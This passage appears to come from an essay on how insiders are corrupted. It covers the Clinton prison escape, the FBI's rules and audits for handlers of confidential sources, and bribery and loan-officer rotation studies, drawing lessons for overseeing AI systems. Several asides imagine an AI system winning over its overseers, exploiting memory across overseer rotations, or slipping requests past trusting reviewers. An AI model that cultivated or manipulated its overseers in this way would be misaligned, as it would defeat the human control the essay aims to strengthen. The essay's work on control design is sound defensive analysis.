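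Joyce Mitchell was a civilian who ran the tailor shop where both men worked. She told police that Matt talked to her every day and made her "feel special". CNN's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell's confession* (2015) recounts the favours she described. Matt first asked her to phone his daughter and check that a painting had arrived. Mitchell knew this was against the rules, but she did it. In November she asked him to paint her children as an anniversary present for her husband, and agreed to give him a pair of boxing gloves in return. She brought him food and two pairs of glasses with lights on them, which he said were for painting at night. Later she brought tools, which he at first said he needed to make frames. She kept helping after he told her about the hole.

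She got very little in return. The portrait wasn't ready for the anniversary, and otherwise she received only attention and a promise that the three of them would live together. She told police she had enjoyed "the thought of a different life", ABC7 News reported.

It isn't clear whether Matt was working towards an escape from the beginning. Charles Guess, the police major who led the manhunt, told A&E that the two men had cultivated Mitchell for many months before they raised the idea. But the Inspector General dated the plot to January 2015, according to WTSP, by which time Matt and Mitchell were already trading favours. Matt may have befriended her first and seen a use for the friendship later. A colleague could have reported the phone call without knowing his intentions, just as one could have reported Lonetree's romance.

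Fear was also a factor. Mitchell said that in late April Matt grabbed and kissed her when they were alone in the shop, then forced her into sexual acts, and that she kept quiet because her husband also worked in the prison. The Inspector General described "numerous sexual encounters" between her and Matt during a period when she was sending love notes to Sweat. Mitchell had an obvious reason to stress coercion, but that doesn't make her account false. Fear after an assault in April could have kept her from backing out or reporting Matt, but it can't explain why she joined the plot. There was already a hole in Matt's cell wall by March 21, and the Inspector General found that she had joined soon after the plot began.

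Mitchell's managers had warnings about her. She had long had a reputation for being too familiar with prisoners, and the supervisor who put her in charge of the shop anyway testified that "staff shortages and production pressures left her no option". Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that officials were investigating her relationship with Sweat by February 2015 but did not interview the relevant witnesses. Rumours of a romance also led the prison to move Sweat out of the shop, The Journal reported. Matt stayed in the shop and carried her notes to Sweat.

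The prison had separated Mitchell from the man in the rumour but left her with his closest friend, who was asking her for things. Moving an overseer from one AI agent to another built on the same model could be just as ineffective.

Mitchell said Matt had planned to kill her husband after the escape. On the night of the escape, she had a panic attack and went to hospital instead of driving to meet Matt and Sweat. Police shot Matt dead three weeks later and captured Sweat two days after that. Mitchell pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of two years and four months to seven years.

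### Gene Palmer's favours

Gene Palmer, a uniformed officer with 27 years' service, had almost exactly the kind of exchange with Matt that Sykes had described. Matt gave him elaborate paintings and told him which prisoners were breaking the rules. Palmer gave Matt paint and brushes, moved prisoners around for him, and four times supplied pliers and a screwdriver, according to the court papers covered in Good Morning America's *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools*. He also let Sweat onto the catwalk behind the cells to change the wiring so that Sweat and Matt could cook better, and he made sure they had adjacent cells.

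The paintings benefited Palmer personally, but the information helped him do his job, which gave him a respectable reason to keep Matt happy. The Mafia cases gave Connolly a similar reason to protect Bulger.

A week before the escape, Mitchell gave Palmer a package of more than a pound of frozen hamburger meat in which she had hidden tools, and he delivered it to Matt's cell. Both Palmer and Mitchell said he did not know about the tools. The Columbian reported that the district attorney, having seen Palmer's statements and a polygraph result, found no reason to think he had knowingly helped the men escape. Palmer did know that the trading was wrong, since he later burned some of the paintings and buried others in the woods. He pleaded guilty to contraband and misconduct charges and got six months in jail and a $5,000 fine.

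If Palmer was telling the truth, nobody had turned him against the prison. He had done so many harmless favours that one more, requested by a colleague, did not seem worth checking. An overseer who has approved a long run of sensible requests from an AI could likewise forward a file without opening it.

### The checks that lapsed

Mitchell got six hacksaw blades past the front gate because nobody searched her bag, although the rules required it. Officers did not use the metal detectors regularly either, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *NYS prisons blasted in inspector general report* (2016). In The Christian Science Monitor's *Frozen meat*, one law enforcement official claimed that Mitchell had bribed officers with baked goods to let her skip the detector. She may have, but bribes may not have been necessary at a gate where bag searches had lapsed.

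Sweat left his cell to work on the route on 85 nights. Officers should have made more than 400 checks on those nights, and the Inspector General concluded that any one of them, done properly, would have exposed him. If each check had independently had just a 1 percent chance of catching him, his chance of getting past 400 of them would have been about 2 percent. The real checks must have been worse than that or, more likely, they all failed for the same reason: officers skipped their rounds. The prisoners had noticed this, and they chose a night when the guard on duty was one who did not make late checks.

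Officers recorded a search of Matt's cell on March 21, but they missed a hole measuring 18½ by 14½ inches in a cell of about 48 square feet, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). Nobody supervised the civilian staff closely, and Mitchell openly ignored the supervisors she had. Officers did better in 2017, when one noticed another tailor-shop worker acting strangely around a prisoner, as Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports.

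None of these checks required anyone to work out what Mitchell felt or whether Palmer was loyal. A bag search stops a blade whether the person carrying it is in love, frightened or careless. Such checks therefore have a considerable advantage over safeguards that try to identify the captured employee, provided that someone does the searching. Clinton let its searches lapse, and a federal prison had a similar gap. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General watched video from that prison and found that staff on the night shift could walk around the metal detector without anyone screening them.

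### How often prisoners corrupt staff

England and Wales publish more figures on the corruption of prison staff by prisoners than most places, though no single number covers all of it. *Prison Officers* (Richards, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that in the year to March 2025 the prison service investigated 42 prison officers, immediate supervisors and custodial managers over an alleged inappropriate relationship with a prisoner or former prisoner, and penalised 23. The service employs slightly more than 20,000 people in these grades, so it penalised about one in a thousand.

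The 23 exclude officers convicted of a crime, because the service dismisses them automatically without recording the type of misconduct. In a second answer, Richards reported that courts had convicted 15 officers in 2025 of misconduct in public office involving a relationship with a prisoner, up from six in 2024 and none in 2020. Together the two counts give 38, or just under two in a thousand, although they cover slightly different periods.

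Penalties have roughly doubled since 2020/21, when there were 11. The number of officers investigated has barely changed, from 40 in 2019/20 to 42 in 2024/25, so the recent growth is in allegations that the service proved or chose to punish. That fits the ministry's explanation for rising dismissals, which is that a stronger anti-corruption unit is catching more people (Prisoners' Advice Service, *NUMBER OF PRISON AND PROBATION STAFF DISMISSED FOR MISCONDUCT DOUBLES*, 2025). The figures don't rule out a real increase in misconduct, because the service can only investigate what it hears about. In the decade before, dismissals over relationships ranged from 3 to 15 a year with no clear trend (Frazer, *Prison Service*, 2021).

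Smuggling is harder to isolate. The broadest figure counts dismissals for all misconduct, including smuggling but also much that has nothing to do with prisoners. Inside Time's *More prison staff appear in court as 1,000 staff have been disciplined* reported that the service dismissed 405 prison and probation staff for misconduct in 2024/25, up from 287 the year before. The 405 dismissals equal about 0.6 percent of the 67,604 staff on full pay in March 2025 (Ministry of Justice, 2025).

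The officers' figures would not have included Mitchell, because she was a civilian. They also leave out nurses and teachers who work in prisons for outside employers, and officers at privately run jails. According to *Record 18 female prison officers dismissed over illicit relationships* (2026), which gives a count for 2025 that a newspaper obtained from the ministry, women who resigned before being dismissed are also missing. No count can include relationships that were never discovered.

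Elsewhere, estimates depend heavily on who is asked. An official inquiry in New South Wales, Australia, found 14 substantiated cases of physical intimacy in ten years. NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Inquiry finds incidents of inmate-staff relationships are rare* (2019) puts this at fewer than two cases a year, or about 0.02 percent of prison, probation and parole employees. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed prisoners instead. In 2011–12, 2.4 percent of state and federal prisoners reported sexual contact with staff during the previous year or since they arrived. This figure can't be converted into a share of staff, because one employee may have had contact with several prisoners. It also includes assaults by staff as well as relationships that prisoners had sought, and nobody verified the answers. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that official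 counts of proven cases miss a lot.

A low rate per officer is also less reassuring for a whole prison, because a prisoner who wants a phone or a blade needs only one corrupt officer. At two proven cases per thousand officers a year, a prison with 300 officers would expect one roughly every 20 months.

Two cases from 2026 show how such relationships get around ordinary supervision. *Newport drug dealer and prison officer jailed over 'intimate' phone relationship* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that in October a judge jailed an officer for 12 months after she and a convicted drug dealer exchanged thousands of messages through a banned mobile phone. Like Lonetree's meetings in Vienna, this contact took place out of the employer's sight. *Two Prison Officers Sentenced After Having A Relationship With Prisoner Brothers* (NWROCU, 2026) reports that in August a court sentenced two officers over relationships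 with two brothers held at the same prison. Pairing those two officers to monitor each other would have achieved very little.

### Which staff are most at risk

Inexperience is the usual explanation for these cases. David Wilson, an emeritus professor of criminology, told openDemocracy that new officers make poor decisions and that prisoners can manipulate them in ways that would not work on an experienced colleague. One of the officers in openDemocracy's investigation was still in her probationary period when her alleged relationship began. The explanation is plausible, and prisons could act on it cheaply by supervising new staff more closely.

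But a list of corrupted officers can't establish this, because it leaves out the loyal ones, as the handler cases did. Suppose half of those caught had served for less than two years. That would be alarming if only a tenth of all officers were that new, but not if half were. The same goes for debt, loneliness and poor support from managers, which are common among people who never break a rule. Experience also brings risks. After 27 years, Palmer had built up a network of favours, and his colleagues had little reason to doubt him.

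Sex is the only characteristic that the official figures break down, and the pattern differs by type of misconduct. Of the 23 officers penalised over relationships in 2024/25, 18 were women. The fact that most prisoners are men probably explains much of this. Of the 405 staff dismissed for misconduct of every kind, 276 were men, although women make up most of the ministry's workforce. A prison that watched its female staff for signs of romance might have noticed Mitchell but would not have noticed Palmer.

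Isolation is worth reducing even if nobody can show that it predicts corruption. Mitchell was alone with Matt when, by her account, he assaulted her. Unlike screening before employment, a second employee in the room would have made both the assault and many of the favours harder, whatever sort of person Mitchell was.

### Suspicion and good prison work

Officials tend to describe corruption as something that prisoners do to staff. Argar (2024), in *Prison Officers*, another ministerial answer, says that it is "often as a result of conditioning and manipulation by prisoners". Conditioning here means getting an officer used to small favours and breaches until a large one seems normal. This fairly describes what happened to Mitchell, but it becomes a problem when training turns it into a general rule and officers learn to hear every compliment or personal question as the start of a plot.

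Most of those remarks are harmless, and an officer who treats them all as threats will be worse at the job. Prisoners warn officers they trust about a planned fight or a cellmate who may kill himself. They also seem to behave better when they think the staff are fair. A 2015 study of prisoners in the Netherlands by Karin Beijersbergen and colleagues found that those who felt fairly and respectfully treated early in their detention were less likely to commit misconduct some weeks later. The researchers could not assign prisoners to kind or unkind officers, so other differences between the prisoners may explain part of the result. But they measured the treatment before the misconduct, so it is less likely that the misconduct led staff to treat those prisoners coldly.

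The aftermath of the escape at Clinton also counts against the idea that hostility keeps a prison safe. The authorities closed the honour block, where well-behaved prisoners had extra privileges. More than 60 prisoners complained of mistreatment, and some said that officers had threatened them with waterboarding. These are allegations, but Jack Beck of the Correctional Association of New York, which has a right to inspect the state's prisons, argued that the same failures of oversight allowed both the escape and the abuse of prisoners by staff. If he is right, nobody was checking on the staff at Clinton who were far too close to two prisoners or on those who were brutal to others.

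A prison can be both warm and secure if its rules govern what staff do. Officers can talk to prisoners about their families and still be forbidden to phone those families, carry packages or accept gifts. It helps if staff report requests routinely and aren't blamed for doing so. If Mitchell had been able to write down that Matt wanted news of his daughter and pass the request to someone else, he might have got his answer and she would not have had a secret to keep. Under the same rule, an AI's overseers could be as polite to it as they like, while someone with no history with the system would decide on its requests.

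This depends on a record that the person under scrutiny can't leave blank. The ombudsman for prisons in England and Wales reported in November 2026 that many investigations into alleged assaults and use of force had lacked evidence because staff had not used their body-worn cameras, according to the Howard League. An AI company has an easier task, since it can log every conversation on its own systems without asking the overseer to switch anything on. But someone still has to read the logs carefully. Clinton had a written record of the search of Matt's cell even though the cell had a hole in it.

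## Whether agencies followed their own countermeasures

The FBI already had rules against much of what Smith did, but his managers excused him from them. After the Leung and Bulger cases, officials wrote stricter rules, which would help only if managers stopped making exceptions for trusted agents.

### The rules written after the scandals

The Justice Department's Inspector General made 11 recommendations in *A Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006), several of which addressed specific failures in the case. The Inspector General recommended that a second agent, called the alternate, meet each source often. The FBI should limit how many years one agent could handle a source, with exceptions only for good cause. Each source's file should have a section for warnings, and supervisors should confirm in writing that they had read it. Agents should record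 every document they passed to a source and everything they discussed. The FBI should also stop granting blanket waivers like the one that let Smith pay Leung alone.

That December the Attorney General issued new rules, *The Attorney General's Guidelines Regarding the Use of FBI Confidential Human Sources*, which class a source as long-term after more than five consecutive years. The FBI then needs written approval to keep using the source, and must ask again every five years. Approval requires the consensus of a committee of FBI agents, FBI lawyers and federal prosecutors. The guidelines also forbid handlers to exchange gifts with sources or socialise with them beyond what the work requires.

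The committee approves the source, so it can renew a relationship without considering whether another agent should take over. It also does not review sources who report on national security. For those, the FBI notifies the department's National Security Division, whose lawyers may ask for the file reviews and may object. Leung reported on Chinese intelligence, so the committee would not have examined her.

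Under the FBI's internal policy, when one agent has handled a long-term source for five years, the head of the field office must personally decide whether the agent may continue, and must decide again every five years. The policy allows an extension only for good cause.

Britain puts more emphasis on separating two jobs. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, one official deals with a source from day to day, and another has general oversight of how the agency uses that source. The government's code of practice calls them the handler and the controller. The law stops one person from doing both jobs, which Smith came close to doing after 1996 as both head of the squad and Leung's handler. But it does not require the controller to attend meetings, and a controller who hears about the source only from the handler is no better placed than Smith's supervisors were.

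### Five of eleven by 2013

In 2013 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI had fully carried out five of the 11 recommendations. The FBI had banned blanket waivers, required periodic background checks on long-term sources, created annual ethics training and conducted counterintelligence polygraphs. It had also begun keeping records of supervisors' file reviews indefinitely, rather than only until the next review 90 days later.

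The agency had not fully carried out six of the measures: the alternate-agent rule, the limit on a handler's time, the warnings section, the supervisors' confirmation that they had read that section, the record of documents and discussions, and enough staff for *validation*, an independent check of whether a source is truthful and under control.

Headquarters could do most of the first five by itself or at long intervals. Most of the other six would have changed how handlers worked from week to week, or taken a lot of staff time. That may explain the split, and the FBI cited its budget when it proposed to reorganise validation. All six were still open in August 2019, partly because the Inspector General had not finished assessing the responses the FBI had sent in October 2015.

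The ban on blanket waivers required managers to judge each exception separately, which looked like progress. The next audit examined how they made those decisions.

### Reasons for keeping the same agent

For its 2019 audit of how the FBI validates its sources, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General asked for the records of every request to keep an agent on a source beyond five years. The FBI could not supply them, because its database did not track the requests or remind agents to make them. Instead, an official compiled a partial list by hand from files that the FBI had already sent to the committee. The list contained 37 sources from 2018 who had had the same handler for at least five years.

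Eight of the 37 entries included no reason for keeping the agent. In the other 29, the reasons were generally that the source trusted the agent, the two had good rapport and the source was productive. The FBI produced no evidence that a field office had refused any request.

Under the policy, good cause can include the agent's unique role in an investigation, technical knowledge that a successor would lack, or the absence of anyone else in the office with the right experience. A manager can check these claims against the case and the staff list. Trust and rapport fit only under a general heading for other circumstances that affect the operation, and the time limit exists to interrupt them. If they count as good cause, the case for an exception gets stronger as the agent and source become closer. Smith could have filled in the form honestly, since Leung trusted him and the CIA praised her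 reporting. Connolly would have had a stronger case, because Bulger and Flemmi refused to work with anyone else.

Some of the 29 approvals may still have been right. The auditors did not assess whether the reasons were valid, and a source who could be killed for talking may well stop if a stranger turns up. But a manager who reads "good rapport" on a form cannot tell whether the relationship is healthy or the source has won over the agent. The manager would learn more if another agent met the source a few times and reported what happened.

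The lack of refusals is weaker evidence than it looks. The list covered agents who had stayed, so it might omit a source whose agent left after a refusal. Field offices also recorded their decisions inconsistently and may have left out some refusals. However, the committee asks handlers in its questionnaire whether they have sought this approval. Offices may have kept even worse records on sources whose cases never reached the committee.

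The auditors could check whether agents had asked for permission, but not whether replacing the 37 would have prevented anything. All of them may have been loyal. The auditors believed that a time limit reduces the risk of an overly familiar relationship, which is reasonable, but they did not compare agents who had stayed and agents who had been replaced. The audit is no evidence against rotation either, because the FBI could not show that it had enforced the limit.

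An AI company that limits how long a researcher may oversee one model should expect similar requests for exceptions. The researcher will say that they know the model's habits and get good work out of it, and that a newcomer would be slower at first. Those claims will often be true, so the company would do better to decide which reasons justify an exception before anyone asks for one.

### The people who reviewed the files

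The FBI cut its validation staff at headquarters from 213 in February 2010 to 29 in March 2019. It had given up posts because it expected spending cuts in 2013, and when the cuts did not come as expected, it moved the posts to field offices. From July 2017 to August 2018, one agent was responsible for validating long-term sources. The agent, who later trained her successor, told the auditors that she had not received adequate training and that no one person could clear the backlog.

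The FBI estimated that nearly half of its long-term sources were waiting for validation in May 2019. The auditors could not verify this, partly because the database marked a source as long-term only if the handler entered that information, so a check on handlers again depended on the handlers themselves.

Reviewers who did get to a file studied only one year of it in depth, however long the source had served. Guidance discouraged them from writing down their conclusions. One analyst could recommend a polygraph to the handler by phone but could not put this in his report. Several officials said field offices did not want negative information on file, because defence lawyers might obtain it and some prosecutors would then refuse to use the source as a witness. That worry is understandable, but keeping doubts out of the file means the next handler does not learn of them.

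In 2017 the FBI began testing a second system, in which field offices picked their own important sources for review. Headquarters wrote a report on each source, a panel at the field office decided whether to keep using the source, and headquarters could then object. By September 2018 the offices had held 718 panels and closed 39 sources. Headquarters agreed with all 679 decisions to keep a source. Some officials suspected that offices were avoiding their troublesome sources and submitting "softballs", though the auditors did not test this.

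The committee set up under the 2006 guidelines intervened more often. It made 414 decisions on long-term sources between February 2016 and November 2018, and closed or attached conditions to 33 percent of the files. It asked the FBI to drop one source who was a child sex offender and to check another's file for unauthorised crimes. In a third case it told the FBI to make sure the head of the field office had approved keeping the same agent.

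The guidelines called for a committee of about ten members, but one FBI official and one Justice Department official generally made the decisions. When one of the two could not attend in July 2018, the committee cancelled the meeting and did not meet for four months.

Reviewers may be more willing to act when they don't work for the office that wants to keep the source. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the two bodies reviewed different sources and the panels may have had easier ones. The committee's 33 percent also combines closures with caveats, questions and recommendations. Each of the four made up 5 to 15 percent of files, so the committee may have closed sources hardly more often than the panels, which closed 5 percent. Nobody has reported how many of the committee's conditions concerned the handler, or what difference they made.

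In September 2018, 235 sources were awaiting review by the committee. The FBI put the number at 95 the following May, but the auditors could not reconcile the drop with the committee's minutes. The guidelines let the FBI keep using a source while a request is pending, so delay benefits anyone who wants to keep using that source. The committee intervened in a third of the files it saw. If it had done the same with the 235 pending cases, about 78 sources were working without a restriction it would have wanted.

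Suspending a source while a review is pending could end an investigation or put the source in danger. An AI company would usually lose much less by suspending one overseer's power to approve requests for a week, so it can use the opposite default and let permission lapse if the review is late.

### Whether long service is a sign of risk

FBI officials told the auditors that length of service was not a useful indicator of risk and that reviewing long-term sources was not a priority. Their scoring system, which began in 2013, gave each risk factor 2 to 5 points. Long service earned 3, too few on its own to put a source in the first group for validation. In December 2015 they removed long service from the scoring. The guidelines still required an enhanced review every five years, and the auditors objected that the officials had stopped complying instead of asking the department to change the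 rule.

The auditors answered with examples, including a 2017 internal investigation of an agent who had hosted at least one long-term source at home several times. These cases show that long relationships can go wrong, but not that they do so more often than short ones. The FBI offered no figures for its view either. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the number of serious problems per year of contact in new and old relationships.

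The argument also conflated a source's length of service with the time the source had spent with one handler. One source may have worked for 12 years with four handlers, and another for six years with one. Even if the FBI is right that long-serving sources are no riskier than new ones, the case for changing handlers still stands.

The FBI agreed to all 16 of the audit's recommendations and then sought to change the guidelines. Stephen Laycock, who headed its intelligence branch, set out the changes in *Proposed Revisions To The Attorney General Guidelines*, and the Attorney General approved them in December 2020. The committee would no longer review every source who reaches five years. Instead, it would review a random sample of at least 60 sources a quarter, drawn equally from four risk levels, from those not validated in the past year. The old system was to continue until the FBI could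 calculate the risk scores. The committee still does not review national security sources, and the guidelines still set no limit on a handler's time with a source.

With random selection, field offices cannot choose the easy cases, and a handler doesn't know when a file will come up. The committee would also see at least 240 of these files a year, up from about 146 long-term sources a year. But a handler's file could go unreviewed for years. The FBI keeps its number of sources secret, but if one risk level contained 1,000 eligible sources and the committee reviewed 15 a quarter, each source would have about a 74 percent chance of going five years without a review. A fixed review after five years, if the FBI had carried it out, would have reached them all.

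No public audit of the new system appears to have followed, so it is unclear whether the committee meets its quota or whether agents still get extensions by citing rapport.

### Clinton two years after the escape

The FBI's auditors relied mainly on files and interviews. New York's Inspector General also sent inspectors into prisons, where they found lapses, many of which an auditor reading only the paperwork might have missed. According to Buffalo Toronto Public Media, her August 2018 report covered surprise inspections at Clinton and three other state prisons. Inspectors found officers asleep on duty, confidential records left unsecured and basement doors open that should have been locked. At Clinton and one other prison, they found mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock. The state suspended seven officers without pay.

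Since the escape, the state had added security cameras and metal detectors, tightened the rules for officers and ordered more frequent and thorough cell searches. The Inspector General praised these reforms. But between May and September 2017, Denise Prell, a supervisor in Clinton's tailor shop, had a romantic relationship with a prisoner. They exchanged love letters, and she smuggled in beef jerky, sweets and cash. She used a false name and a prepaid phone to avoid discovery. The Associated Press (2018) reported that she pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received a year in jail and $13,000 in fines and fees.

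Prell almost certainly knew Mitchell's story, because the corrections department had chosen her to advise Patricia Arquette, who played Mitchell in a television series about the escape. Smith, too, had carried on his affair while investigating Richard Miller for a similar one. Training often relies on cautionary tales like these, and Prell and Smith each knew one unusually well. The Inspector General nevertheless recommended more training for civilian staff on manipulation by prisoners, along with more cameras and better visibility in the tailor shops. The department agreed to all of it. Cameras and clear sightlines seem more likely to work than training, because they don't depend on an employee recognising that she is being manipulated.

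The reforms may have prevented other relationships, so this new one does not prove that they failed. It ended within months and without an escape, after officials followed up an officer's suspicions more thoroughly than they had the rumours about Mitchell.

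## Experiments and field studies on rotation

The FBI could not show that it had enforced its five-year limit on handlers, so its experience provides little evidence about whether such a limit works. Economists have tested rotation more directly. In a laboratory they can decide who meets whom, and in the field they can study banks that rotate loan officers on a schedule unrelated to performance.

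### Abbink's bribery game

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation for federal staff in posts especially open to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) used a game to test whether this would reduce bribery. Abbink, an economist, knew of no earlier study of the question and saw reasons for doubt. Rotation is expensive, because each new official has to learn the job. People also bribe officials they don't expect to deal with again, as had happened in the choice of Olympic host cities.

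One player acts as a firm and another as a public official, although the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. In each round the firm can offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the currency of the game. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers. If the official accepts, the firm also pays the amount it offered, and the official receives three times as much. The official then chooses between an honest decision, which gives each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gives the firm 56 and the official 30 but takes 3 from each of the other 16 people in the session. Every accepted bribe carries a 0.3 percent chance that both players lose all their earnings and have to stop. For an official who took a bribe in all 30 rounds, the total risk would be about 9 percent.

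A bribe of 6 talers, which was popular among players who stayed with one partner, leads to these payoffs:

| | Firm | Official | Each of the 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, corrupt decision | 48 | 48 | −3 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |

The corrupt deal leaves the firm and the official each 12 talers better off and costs everyone else 48 talers in total. But the official earns 54 talers instead of 48 if she takes the bribe and then decides honestly. The firm loses 8 talers if she does this and gains 12 if she delivers, so it should offer the bribe only if it thinks she is at least 40 percent likely to deliver. If the two will never meet again, a selfish official has no reason to deliver, and a firm that realises this will offer nothing.

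Future meetings change the calculation. Suppose the firm keeps paying as long as the official delivers, and stops for good once she cheats it. Cheating gains her 6 talers now and loses her 12 in every later round with that firm, because she then earns 36 talers instead of 48. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that the two meet again. Her expected loss is

12(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 12δ / (1 − δ),

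which is at least 6 when δ is at least one third. Above that point corruption pays, if we ignore the small risk of disqualification. (Abbink's players knew that the game would end after 30 rounds, and perfectly rational players would reason backwards from the last round and never begin. His did not behave that way.)

Abbink compared 18 pairs who stayed together for all 30 rounds with 54 people whom a computer re-matched at random every round. With re-matching, the average offer fell by 43.7 percent, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers. The share of rounds in which officials made the corrupt decision fell by about two thirds, from 43.3 to 14.3 percent. Part of this fall came from the drop in bribes. Re-matched officials turned bribes down about as often as officials in fixed pairs, but they were less likely to make the corrupt decision after receiving an offer, and firms responded by offering less.

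The re-matching was also less thorough than the players thought. They played in groups of three firms and three officials, without knowing how small the groups were, so an official had a one-in-three chance of meeting the same firm in the next round. If the firm could have recognised her and refused to pay, cheating would have cost her an average of 4 talers in each later round, which exceeds the 6 talers she gained if two or more rounds were left. But the officials were anonymous, so the firm could not tell which one had cheated it.

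Rotation within a small group of people who know each other may therefore achieve much less than Abbink's figures suggest. If three overseers take turns with one AI system that remembers earlier sessions, it can resume with each of them where it left off. A larger pool would help, as would wiping the memory between overseers.

Abbink did not assign people at random to the two versions of the experiment, because he took the data on fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same software in the same laboratory. The two groups of students may therefore have differed, though probably not enough to explain a fall of two thirds. He also warned that the experiment can show the direction of the effect but not its size in a real office, and that it leaves out the cost of training newcomers.

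### What later experiments changed

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports bribery experiments in both countries. Officials in both were less likely to return the favour when they faced strangers. German firms seem to have expected this, since they offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes. The change was not statistically significant among Chinese firms. Bühren attributes the difference to *guanxi*, a norm of strong mutual ties that may lead people to expect even strangers to return a favour. That is possible, but effects of similar size can be significant in one group and not in another.

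In Abbink's game, an official could take the bribe and still decide honestly. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation didn't change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and so made fewer harmful decisions. The calculation with δ can't explain the drop in acceptance, because it depends on the official's temptation to cheat. Fisar and colleagues found the firms' continued offers consistent with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

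Rotation changed how officials behaved in all three experiments, but it did not always discourage the people trying to bribe them. An organisation should therefore not expect rotation to stop attempts to win over its overseers, and it still needs them to report those attempts.

Evidence from real offices is much weaker. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of customs services by the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes a case from Moldova. The customs administration there rotated 80 percent of the staff at its office in the city of Cahul in 2002, and the office then reportedly collected more revenue in a week than it had in the previous month. But the figure comes from the administration that ordered the rotation, and it covers one office for one week, when the new staff knew that their superiors were watching. In Kenya, about 70 percent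 of 107 people who worked in customs agreed that rotation had raised revenue, though this is opinion rather than a measurement of revenue.

Rotation has also failed. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. In Shenzhen, China, several rounds of rotation did not stop bribery in one customs division, because the division had copied practices that others already followed. U4 also describes an economic model in which rotation can increase corruption through middlemen, who make sure they know each new official.

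### Loan officers who expect a successor

An overseer's reports can become unreliable without a bribe. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina who had begun to hide bad news about their own borrowers. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. These tasks conflict because an officer who downgrades a firm after managing it for two years casts doubt on her own earlier judgement. A newcomer can report the same problem without embarrassment and looks alert for finding it.

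The bank recommended that no officer handle a firm for more than three years. It didn't always follow this rule, but once an officer had been with a firm for 34 months, there was a 58 percent chance the relationship would end within the next three months. The date depended on when she had started with the firm, not on how the firm was doing. The researchers had records on 1,248 firms, 100 officers and 4,191 relationships between them. Argentina's public credit register also gave them the ratings other banks gave the same firms in the same months. If a firm's finances got worse, the other banks should have noticed too, so a change in one officer's rating relative to theirs probably reflected a change in how she reported.

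At the end of the first year of a relationship, firms that an officer rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than firms rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year this gap had disappeared, because officers were giving good ratings to firms that were heading for trouble. By the end of the third year, when a successor was probably about to arrive, the gap was 28 points because officers had started to downgrade weak firms.

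Officers who kept their firms showed the same pattern, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change their reports. The bank also had a second rating, calculated by computer from accounts and repayment records. That rating did not become more accurate as rotation approached, which suggests that the officers had been collecting the facts all along but leaving the bad ones out of their own ratings.

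An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later had about 15 percent fewer firms to manage. If her successor exposed the problem instead, the loss was several times greater (two to four times in the paper's introduction, four to five times in its detailed results). Newcomers who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no penalty. Rotation had no visible effect on the reports of the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were already established. The prospect of a successor may likewise have no effect on a senior AI overseer with an established reputation.

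Of the rotation studies, this one comes closest to the problem of an overseer who depends on the success of the party she oversees. A researcher who has vouched for a model for two years is in much the same position as these loan officers, and knowing that a successor will take over might persuade her to report a worrying log before someone else finds it. But the bank wanted to know which loans were bad, and newcomers could report them without harming their careers. If an AI company blames newcomers for delaying a product, they will learn to keep quiet.

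Ratings were also least informative at the end of the second year, when the successor was still a year away. An organisation that rotates people on a known date may get candid reports mainly as that date approaches. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest choosing the date at random, so that a successor might arrive at any time. This could preserve much of the benefit with fewer moves, so less knowledge would be lost and less training needed. Their data can't show whether two years would be a better limit than three, because the bank used only one limit.

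### Loans that outlast the lender's posting

A bank in India also moved its loan officers after about three years, with a much worse result. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) examined 43,771 crop loans that 44 officers made at 14 rural branches between 2005 and 2012. Each loan was due in full after a year, so an officer knew that a loan she made in her last few months would fall due after she left.

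Officers could expect to leave a branch after 36 months, although the actual date varied by a few months. Compared with earlier loans, the default rate was 10 percentage points higher for loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected time at the branch, 18 points higher for the last three months, and 22 points higher for the last month. Overall, 63 percent of loans defaulted, but this means only that the farmer missed the due date. The bank classed 27 percent as non-performing, the more serious category.

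The researchers explain this by the officers' dependence on *soft information*, meaning judgements that only the person in contact with the borrower can make, such as whether a farmer is honest or has relatives who would help after a bad harvest. A third party can verify *hard information*, such as a tax return or a record of past payments, but most of these farmers had no accounts and filed no tax returns. If a loan failed after a change of officer, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower carelessly or the second had neglected to follow up. Each could blame the other, so neither had much reason to make an effort.

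Officers seem to have been careful about the one thing a successor could easily check. Towards the end of their postings, they were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before, yet their loans failed more often. This makes it less likely that they had stopped caring about their work, and more likely that they were skimping on it where nobody could prove it.

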